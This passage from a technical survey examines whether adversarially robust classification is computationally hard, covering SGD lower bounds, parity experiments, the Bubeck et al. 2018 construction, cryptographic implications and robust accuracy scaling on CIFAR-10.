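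### Lower bounds for ordinary SGD

Ideally, a lower bound for the networks people train would not rely on statistical queries at all. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between SGD and the query model "tenuous" and list problems where SGD does better than query bounds suggest, including some versions of tensor principal component analysis. They prove lower bounds for unmodified SGD that uses one fresh example per step.

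Their idea is easiest to see with a single neuron that reads the input only through w·x. The gradient on an example x is then a·x for some number a, so after T steps of size η,

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\,(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_Tx_T).$$

If the inputs were Gaussian and the numbers a_t were constants, w would perform a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with any hidden direction would stay around 1/√d. In real training, each a_t depends on x_t and on all earlier steps. Barzilai and Shamir prove that w still behaves like this random walk as long as the average gradient is close to zero and a few enormous values of a_t don't dominate the sum. They conclude that SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn periodic functions of a hidden direction, the continuous analogues of parities, from polynomially many examples.

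These theorems concern SGD on a standard loss. Adversarial training would add the attack's perturbation to each x_t. But if the input enters a network only through the first-layer weights, an attack that follows the gradient moves x within the span of those weight vectors and so adds no new directions. The random-walk picture should therefore hold for adversarial training too, though this is only a plausibility argument.

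The query bound applies to a hidden subspace chosen at random. No particular subspace is easier for a fully connected network with a rotationally symmetric random initialisation, because rotating the hidden coordinates of the data rotates the whole training run with them, including every perturbation of bounded Euclidean length. Convolutional networks and optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately break this symmetry.

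Parities lack this symmetry, and the question took longer to settle for them. The query bound does not rule out that some fixed parity, such as the one over all d bits, is easy to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that every fixed parity over many bits is hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, when training starts from a standard Gaussian initialization and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The theorem gives explicit constants. For the parity of all 5,000 bits, with 5,001 hidden neurons (enough to express it exactly) and noise of variance 1, it covers training runs of up to about 10²² steps. Over such runs, the paper's measure of success, which is 0 for no correlation with the labels and 1 for a perfect match, stays below 10⁻¹²⁰. The proof uses a linear loss, which keeps the distribution of the weights symmetric enough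 to analyse.

### What reusing a batch can and cannot do

Several results since 2024 show that networks can learn much faster than earlier lower bounds seemed to allow when training reuses batches. Those earlier bounds are of a weaker kind than the bound for the robust task.

The target y = φ(v·x) depends on one hidden direction v of d-dimensional Gaussian data. One-pass SGD on the squared loss, which uses each example once, uses the label only through averages of y·h(x). *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) calls these correlational queries, as opposed to general queries h(x, y). How hard it is to learn with them depends on the target's information exponent k, the lowest degree above zero at which φ has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. Barzilai and Shamir show that ordinary SGD needs about d^(k−1) examples when k is at least 2, which is about d² for φ = He₃.

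Reusing an example changes this because the first step on (x, y) adds a multiple of y·x to the weights. The network's output on the same x then depends on y, so the next gradient on that example includes terms such as y². The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes this as a transformation of the label, which takes the gradient outside the class of correlational queries. For φ = He₃, the label y has no correlation with (v·x)² − 1, but the average product of y² and (v·x)² − 1 is 36, so the transformation lowers the degree of the signal from 3 to 2.

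*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that when batches of size proportional to d are reused, two steps are enough to learn some features for which single-pass methods need a number of steps that grows without limit. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) extends the comparison to training that uses the whole dataset at every step. The relevant limit is then the generative exponent, the lowest degree that any transformation of the label can reach.

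The speed-ups that reuse gives on hidden-direction targets come from transforming the label, which doesn't help on the robust task. The robust task's label takes only two values, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The 2018 bound also allows general queries, and both classes match the Gaussian's moments up to degree m, so there is no lower-degree signal for a transformation to uncover. Reuse could in principle still help by exposing individual examples, as in the networks of Abbe and colleagues.

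### Experiments on parities and hidden directions

In the classic experiment, from *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons to predict the parity of a random subset of d bits. The network was large enough to represent every such parity, but learning got slower as d grew, and at around d = 30 accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they trained.

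The paper's theory explains why a dimension of only 30 is enough to make gradient-based training fail. At any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient's variance over the choice of subset is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most about G/33,000, and estimating the gradient that accurately by averaging over examples takes about a billion of them. The paper also cites a similar bound for periodic functions of a hidden direction.

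In a second experiment, each input was a set of k small pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network trained only on the label learned far more slowly than one that also received the slope of each line, even though the first had 20,000 training steps and the second had 2,500. The gap widened quickly with k, until the network trained only on the label made no visible progress. Both versions used the same kind of network, so the difference came from the information in the gradients.

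Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent can learn the parity of k random bits out of d in polynomial time if and only if k stays constant as d grows. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that SGD learns parities of a few bits near the computational limit.

The experiment closest to the robust task uses hidden-direction data. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 5d hidden neurons to tell a standard Gaussian from a distribution that differs from it along one direction. In their main setting, the law along that direction is the two-point law A with a smoothing of δ = 1/11. Its fourth moment, the first that differs from the Gaussian's, is about 1.35 instead of 3. The networks learned to separate the classes with about d² examples per class, but not with a number proportional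 to d. This matches the figure given earlier for spectral methods on law A. Random features, which keep the first layer fixed at random values, stayed at chance even with d² examples.

Networks find a hidden direction about as efficiently as the best known methods when the first unmatched moment is low, which suggests that the predicted thresholds apply to real training. If networks do no better than spectral methods as m grows, finding the direction is already infeasible for them at m = 19.

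*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) studies how such learning proceeds when the classes differ in three ways. The network first learns the direction in which the means differ, then the one in which the covariances differ, and last the one visible only in higher moments. Long plateaus separate these steps. The 2018 task has a direction of the first kind, since the label-revealing coordinate shifts the mean. No other direction distinguishes the classes in moments below degree m + 1.

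*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that training can plateau like this without being stuck in a bad local minimum. The paper represents the parity of all the input bits by a tree of small tensors, one for each exclusive-or, and proves that no spurious local minimum of minimum norm obstructs learning it. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. Barzilai and Shamir attribute this to flatness, meaning that the average gradient is so weak that noise determines where the weights go.

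### What training should do on the 2018 task

Bubeck and colleagues trained no networks on their task, but the bound makes fairly specific predictions. If training cannot tell the hidden part of the data from a Gaussian, it must produce the same classifier as it would on a simplified task with no hidden structure:

$$\text{class 0: } (0,\,g), \qquad \text{class 1: } (\rho,\,g), \qquad g \text{ a standard Gaussian in } d \text{ dimensions.}$$

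Ordinary training on this task only has to learn the label-revealing coordinate. A small ρ slows training because the gradient for that coordinate's weight is proportional to ρ, but the slowdown is only polynomial. The trained classifier is close to the threshold at ρ/2 described earlier, so a perturbation slightly longer than ρ/2 makes it wrong on almost every input.

When adversarial training uses ε > ρ, the attack can move the class-1 point (ρ, g) onto the class-0 point (0, g) for any Gaussian part g. Any label the classifier gives to (0, g) is wrong for one of the two classes. Its robust errors on the two classes therefore sum to at least 1, and its average robust accuracy is at most 50%. The logarithmic loss under attack is likewise at least log 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss of a classifier that gives both labels equal probability everywhere.

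| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed inputs | Robust accuracy at the same ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | near 100% | 0% for ε slightly above ρ/2 |
| Adversarial, ε well below ρ/2 | near 100% | near 100% |
| Adversarial, ε > ρ | may fall to 50% | at most about 50% |

In the last case, adversarial training does not improve the network's robustness, and it may reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs by discouraging the network from using the label-revealing coordinate. A linear classifier, for example, minimizes its adversarial loss at this ε by setting every weight to zero, which gives a loss of log 2.

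These predictions apply to fresh examples. Results on a fixed training set could be very different, because a large enough network can memorise it. Two random points in 150,528 dimensions are about 550 apart, so a classifier could label every training point correctly with a robust radius well over 200 and still be at chance on new data. Its adversarial loss would then fall far below 0.69 on the training set but not on new data.

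This experiment would produce robust accuracy near 100% on the training set and near 50% on the test set. A shortage of data would not explain this gap on the 2018 task, since a number of examples proportional to d already determines a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to a shortage of data. A gap between robust training and test accuracy therefore can't show by itself whether a learner lacks data or computing time.

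## How contrived the distribution is

The 2018 task depends on four choices: a coordinate that reveals the label, hidden distributions that match many Gaussian moments, a Gaussian background, and a learner that starts with no knowledge of the hidden subspace. Changing these one at a time shows what each contributes and whether natural data might have something similar.

### The label-revealing coordinate

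As shown earlier, the task is hard to learn without this coordinate, even when nobody perturbs the inputs. The robustness requirement therefore makes the task hard only by preventing the learner from relying on the coordinate.

Adding the label to the input in this way works for any hard learning problem. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that some class of functions of n bits is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. The construction repeats each input bit 2k + 1 times and appends the label as one last bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from that bit. Someone who knows the function can withstand k flipped bits by taking a majority vote within each block. But a robust learner has to be right even when the last bit is wrong, so it must have learned the original function.

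This generality makes the recipe less convincing as an explanation of adversarial examples, because all the hardness comes from the original problem. To apply it to photographs, one would have to show that recognising objects is hard to learn without the fragile cues.

Natural data probably have no single coordinate that gives away the label, but they could easily have many weak cues that do so together. The construction can be changed to reflect this. Replace the coordinate with 10,000 independent features that are standard Gaussians in class 0 and have a mean of 0.0465 instead of 0 in class 1. Each feature alone predicts the label with 50.9% accuracy, while their sum predicts it with 99% accuracy. The class means are 4.65 apart, so an adversary makes these features useless by moving every input 2.33 towards the other class. If the hidden part looks Gaussian to the learner, its robust accuracy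 cannot noticeably exceed the probability that a standard Gaussian is below 2.33 − ε:

| Perturbation size ε | Best robust accuracy without the hidden directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 2.33 or more | 50% |

Someone who knows the hidden directions can do much better if the dimension is high enough to allow a robust radius above 2.33. This variant is not in the 2018 paper, but the same proof covers it. The sudden drop to chance in the original task therefore happens because the task puts the whole shortcut into one coordinate. With many weak cues, robust accuracy falls gradually, and a learner that never finds the hidden directions can still be well above chance at moderate ε.

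### Exact moment matching

If the distributions along the hidden directions did not match the Gaussian's low moments, simple statistics would reveal the subspace. For example, if the variance along each hidden direction were 1 + r instead of 1, principal component analysis could detect the excess from about d/r² examples. For a colour image with 150,528 dimensions, that is 15 million examples when r is 0.1 and 1.5 billion when r is 0.01.

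The match does not have to be perfect, because a mismatch well below the tolerance does not help the learner. In the previous section's instance, with 100 hidden directions, overlaps of at most 0.25 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counting argument still works if the variance is off by 5 parts in 100,000. But the queries in Theorem 4.1 are exponentially accurate, so the mismatches in low moments must be exponentially small too.

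Part of this ingredient has a plausible counterpart in natural data. No single pixel or pair of pixels separates cats from dogs, and the cues that survive small perturbations, such as overall shape, depend on many pixels at once, so robust high-order signals are easy to imagine. But the construction also requires the two classes to agree on every low-order statistic in every direction, and no natural dataset is known to have that property. Recentring and rescaling the data can equalise means and covariances, but the third and fourth moments need not agree.

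### The Gaussian background

The problem stays hard under any known transformation of the Gaussian data, so the inputs can look like photographs instead of noise. Let F be a function that turns a Gaussian vector y into an image, such as a generative network. A query h about the images is the same as the query h(F(y)) about the vectors, so a learner that could classify the images could also classify the vectors, and the image task is at least as hard. A robust classifier still exists if F does not bring points much closer together. For example, if F never shrinks a distance by more than half, the robust radius falls by at most half. The coordinate that reveals the label can be one extra pixel.

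Two classes of realistic images could therefore form a hard task, and a statistical-query learner could not tell either class from the generator's ordinary output. The labels would be strange, because an image's class would depend on whether certain hidden components of y lie near the roots of one Hermite polynomial or of the next. Realistic inputs alone do not rule out this kind of hardness, so the question is whether classes that people care about could ever depend on the inputs this way.

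Other backgrounds can give the hidden direction away. Suppose the coordinates of x are independent and equal to +1 or −1, and we replace the component along v with a draw a from law A. The result is

$$x' = x + (a - v\cdot x)\,v.$$

If v is spread over many coordinates, each coordinate changes by much less than 1. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 then recovers x, and subtracting x from x′ leaves a multiple of v, so one example is enough to find the hidden direction. The Gaussian avoids this because its components are independent along any set of perpendicular axes, so a change in one component can't be detected from the others. Up to scale, it is the only distribution that has independent components and looks the same in every direction.

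### Side information about the subspace

The query bound assumes that the learner knows the family of subspaces but has no information about which one applies. Each subspace in the 2018 family comes with fixed axes, so a learner that is told the subspace can classify robustly at once.

A partial hint can help almost as much. Suppose the learner has a direction u whose overlap with a hidden direction v is t. As shown earlier, the chi-squared distance from the Gaussian along u is at most t^(2(m+1)) times the distance along v. A test that looks only along u needs at least roughly one over this number of examples. For the law on 10 points, with m = 19 and a smoothing of δ = 0.01, this gives:

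| Overlap of u with v | Examples needed, at least roughly |
|---|---|
| 0.0026 (a random direction in 150,528 dimensions) | 10¹⁰³ |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.7 | 870,000 |
| 0.9 | 38 |

A related task can supply such a hint. Suppose a second dataset has standard Gaussian inputs x, each labeled +1 or −1 according to the sign of v·x. The expected value of label times input is about 0.8v, so averaging this product over the examples gives an estimate of v's direction. With 1.5 million examples in 150,528 dimensions, the estimate has an overlap of about 0.93 with v, which is enough to make the original problem easy along that direction. With k hidden directions, the learner needs a hint for each.

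For images, the assumption of no side information looks implausible. The same edges, textures and shapes matter for many different classifications, and practitioners routinely reuse a network trained on one task for another. However, a related task helps only if it reveals the hidden directions through simpler statistics. If many tasks each hide the same directions behind 19 matched moments, all of them could be equally infeasible for a statistical-query learner.

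### What would count as natural

Bubeck and colleagues did not present their distribution as realistic. In May 2018 they listed three ways to strengthen the evidence for their thesis and called hardness for natural distributions the most important. The 2019 conference version keeps only this one. They say it is difficult because the concept of a natural distribution is "fuzzy" and researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution for images should look like. Without a definition, nobody can prove that robust learning is hard, or that it is easy, for all natural distributions.

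Theorists also use "artificial" in a second sense. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) calls the earlier hard tasks artificial because they do not correspond to natural concept classes, meaning families of classifiers that people study for their own sake, such as linear ones. A result about a natural class can still rely on a data distribution that nobody would meet in practice.

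Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone can deliberately plant a hidden direction in a model, so hidden directions can matter even if they don't occur naturally.

### Cryptography from hard robust tasks

Degwekar and colleagues offer an indirect argument that natural tasks are not hard in this way. They prove that if a task has a robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of most cryptography.

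The proof starts with one efficient adversary P that perturbs the examples, turning the two classes into two new distributions. Suppose a robust classifier gets at least 90% of each class right after perturbation, while no efficiently learned classifier gets more than 60% right overall. The robust classifier labels at least 90% of one new distribution and at most 10% of the other as class 1, so their total variation distance is at least 0.8. For any efficient algorithm, the fractions labeled class 1 differ by at most 0.2, because 60% accuracy is ten points above chance.

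If two distributions are statistically far apart but hard for efficient algorithms to distinguish, a standard theorem turns them into a one-way function, provided both can be sampled efficiently. The theorem requires the square of the statistical distance (0.8² = 0.64) to exceed the efficient distinguishing advantage (0.2), which holds here. Roughly, the function takes the random bits that generate an example, together with its class, and outputs the perturbed example. Inverting the function would usually reveal the class. This part of the proof requires that a robust classifier exist, but it doesn't have to run quickly.

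If the robust classifier is also efficient, the task comes close to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. To encrypt a bit, draw a fresh example of the corresponding class and perturb it with P. To decrypt it, apply the robust classifier. This requires two more conditions:

- Someone who has seen only training examples must be able to generate fresh examples of both classes.
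- The person who sets up the system must be able to create a task together with its robust classifier.

The task based on pseudorandom functions fails the first condition, because nobody without the key can produce new examples. Image generators come much closer to meeting that condition for photographs. The obstacle for photographs is the second condition, because the task arises naturally and doesn't come with a robust classifier.

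Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, could be obtained from image classification. They therefore suggest, optimistically, the fourth explanation on the 2018 list, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers have not yet discovered that algorithm. For images, the alternative would be that the human visual system works like a secret key, allowing people to classify perturbed pictures that no efficient learner could learn to classify.

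The strength of this argument depends on what "hard" means. The theorem requires a single efficient adversary that defeats every efficient learner without adapting to the classifier it attacks. The 2018 task has such an adversary, which sets the label-revealing coordinate to 0. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient of the network they target, and even these leave the best defended networks with accuracy far above chance. Image classification is therefore not known to meet the theorem's condition.

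A weaker definition lets the adversary query the classifier before choosing the perturbation. Degwekar and colleagues note that for any time limit T, one can then build a single adversary that defeats every classifier running within that limit, but the adversary may need more time than T. They know of no way to get one-way functions from this, so robust image classification could be hard in the weaker sense without any cryptographic consequences.

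The theorem also concerns all polynomial-time algorithms, while the 2018 bound concerns only statistical-query algorithms. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the parity task with copied bits, but Gaussian elimination solves it, so its hardness for statistical queries does not yield a one-way function. Natural images could likewise be hard for gradient-based training without yielding a new cipher. The surprise that Degwekar and colleagues describe is therefore not evidence against hardness that applies only to statistical-query algorithms.

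If the 2018 task is hard for all efficient algorithms, as its authors believe, then the theorem applies to it and one-way functions exist. One-way functions can exist only if P differs from NP, so an unconditional proof that the task is hard would also prove that P differs from NP. This is why the known unconditional bounds cover only restricted families of algorithms.

Polynomial time is a crude measure of what is feasible, and Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use it only as a proxy for efficiency. A robust classifier that takes 10³⁰ operations to train may be out of reach in practice, but a polynomial-time algorithm can require that many operations, so this difficulty would not imply that a one-way function exists.

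The requirement that the adversary be efficient matters too, because adversarial examples do little harm if nobody can find them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a task in which this happens. Each input carries a short digital signature, and the classifier checks it before giving a label. To cause an error, an attacker has to change the content and forge a matching signature, which takes too long for any efficient algorithm if the signature scheme is secure. An attacker with unlimited time can do it with a small perturbation. (An error-correcting code protects the key for checking the signature, so that the attacker cannot cheaply replace that instead.)

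In this task, hardness protects the classifier rather than obstructing the learner as it does in the 2018 task. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse similar to the one above. Under mild conditions, any such gap between efficient and computationally unlimited attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. Ordinary image classifiers show no sign of this protection, since a few gradient steps usually fool them.

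### Robust learning of simpler classes

Another way to judge how contrived the task is would be to look for the same gap in classes that theorists already study. The simplest is the class of halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that label an input x by the sign of w·x. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, show that robust learning is easy for this class when some halfspace is perfectly robust. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes w·x by at most ε‖w‖. With labels y of +1 and −1, a halfspace is therefore robust on a training example if

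$$y\,(w\cdot x) > \varepsilon\,\|w\|.$$

These conditions define a convex set of weights w, and the ellipsoid method finds a point in it in polynomial time. The same approach works for any set of perturbations if an efficient algorithm can decide whether a point is in the set and, if not, find a plane separating the point from the set. For the usual norms, a different algorithm handles labels flipped by random noise.

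Ordinary learning is easy for the slightly richer class of classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial. But Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan that learning this class robustly against perturbations with a limited maximum norm is computationally intractable, even when a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. One source of difficulty is that finding the worst perturbation means maximising a quadratic polynomial over a cube. This includes, as a special case, the NP-hard problem of cutting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them.

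This is probably the best evidence that a gap between ordinary and robust learning can exist without a label-revealing coordinate. However, the hardness applies only to the worst data distribution and, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi describe the result, only to learners that must output a quadratic classifier. The 2018 bound is stronger on the second point because it allows the learner to output any classifier.

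Halfspaces are also harder to learn when none of them fits the data perfectly. Diakonikolas and colleagues allow any share of the examples to contradict the best halfspace and aim to find one that does nearly as well at a slightly smaller perturbation size. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace gets wrong and uses a standard method to update the halfspace. If the best halfspace gets every picked example right, about 1/γ² updates are enough, where γ is the perturbation size relative to the size of the data. Few runs pick only such examples, so the algorithm starts over many times and keeps the best result.

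The running time is 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in d for Euclidean perturbations, and d^O(1/γ²) for the maximum norm. At 8/255, a perturbation size commonly used for images, 1/γ² is about 1,000, so this guarantee has no practical value there. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound for the maximum norm, but it assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, that even approximating 3-SAT takes exponential time. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Fortnow reported in October 2026 also refutes this stronger assumption, since an algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly can also approximate it. The lower bound is still valid as a conditional theorem, but it no longer rules out a faster algorithm because its condition is false.

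Robust learning on bit strings can fail because the data contain too little information, however much computation the learner uses. Gourdeau and colleagues use a different definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to match the true label at every perturbed point, even where that differs from the original input's label. Suppose the label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are equal in all the data. No number of examples can distinguish these two rules, but they disagree once either bit is flipped. Any classifier the learner outputs therefore has robust error of at least 1/2, averaged over the two rules. A version of this argument rules out distribution-free robust learning for every non-trivial class, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

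The same paper has a more natural example with uniformly random inputs. A monotone conjunction is true when all the bits in some set are 1. If the set has 40 bits, the chance that a million random examples include even one positive is about one in a million, so the learner almost certainly sees only negative examples and learns almost nothing about the set. Always answering "false" is still extremely accurate on unaltered inputs. But an adversary that can flip 20 bits can make the conjunction true for about half of all inputs. For inputs of n bits, Gourdeau and colleagues show that efficient robust learning is possible when the adversary flips at most on the order of log n bits, and impossible when the number of flips grows faster than that.

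Bubeck and colleagues were looking for a natural distribution on which robust learning is hard only because of computation, and none of these results provides one. The result for conjunctions uses a natural distribution, but the difficulty comes from a lack of information. Robust learning of quadratic classifiers is computationally hard, but only on worst-case data.

### Robust accuracy on images

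Adversarial training should do no better than chance on the original 2018 task once ε exceeds ρ, but it does far better than chance on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. In their 2019 conference paper, Bubeck and colleagues reported that the state of the art had barely improved in a year. By 2024 the best published accuracy had reached 71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a perturbation size of 8/255 in every colour value. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74%. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28%.

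These networks must therefore have learned robust signals that are common in natural images and accessible to gradient-based training. In the 2018 task, no such signal is accessible to a statistical-query learner, so the original construction can't be a literal model of CIFAR-10. The variant with many weak cues fits better, because it allows robust accuracy well above chance. It predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy that depends on the strength of the accessible cues and can't be raised by any feasible amount of data or computing power.

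Bartoldson and colleagues provide some evidence on whether there is such a ceiling. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. E is the loss that remains when N and D grow without limit. With ideal synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%.

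They then showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on the attacked images is also about 90%. The remaining errors come mostly from images the attack changed so much that the original label no longer fits, such as a horse that no longer looks like one. Part of the gap between 75% and 100% therefore comes from a flaw in the benchmark, which keeps the original label even when the perturbed image no longer matches it.

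The human result is the main evidence that a robust classifier exists for images, but the attack targeted a network, and nobody can follow the gradient of a person's visual system. An attack designed for people might lower their accuracy further, so 90% is closer to an upper limit on human robustness than to a measurement of it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which images made to fool robust networks also fooled people who had plenty of time to look. Images made with ordinary networks fooled only people who had to answer quickly.

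Human vision is also weaker evidence that robust classifiers can be learned efficiently than that they exist. People learn to recognise new objects from few examples, but they start with a visual system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which may give them a great deal of the side information discussed above. Their robustness therefore does not show that a learner starting from labelled images alone could become equally robust with a feasible amount of computation.

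In the scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited high-quality data, current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human accuracy, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is nearly a billion times more than their best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. They conclude that progress requires better algorithms and architectures, which is consistent with the fourth explanation.

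The shape of the curve also bears on the third explanation. If robust signals in images were hidden from gradient-based training as they are in the 2018 task, robust accuracy should level off below human accuracy. The fitted curve keeps rising slowly and levels off at about human accuracy, which suggests a problem that needs a great deal of computation more than an exponentially hard one. But the curve is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude in computation, and every network trained so far is consistent with a ceiling anywhere between 75% and 90%.
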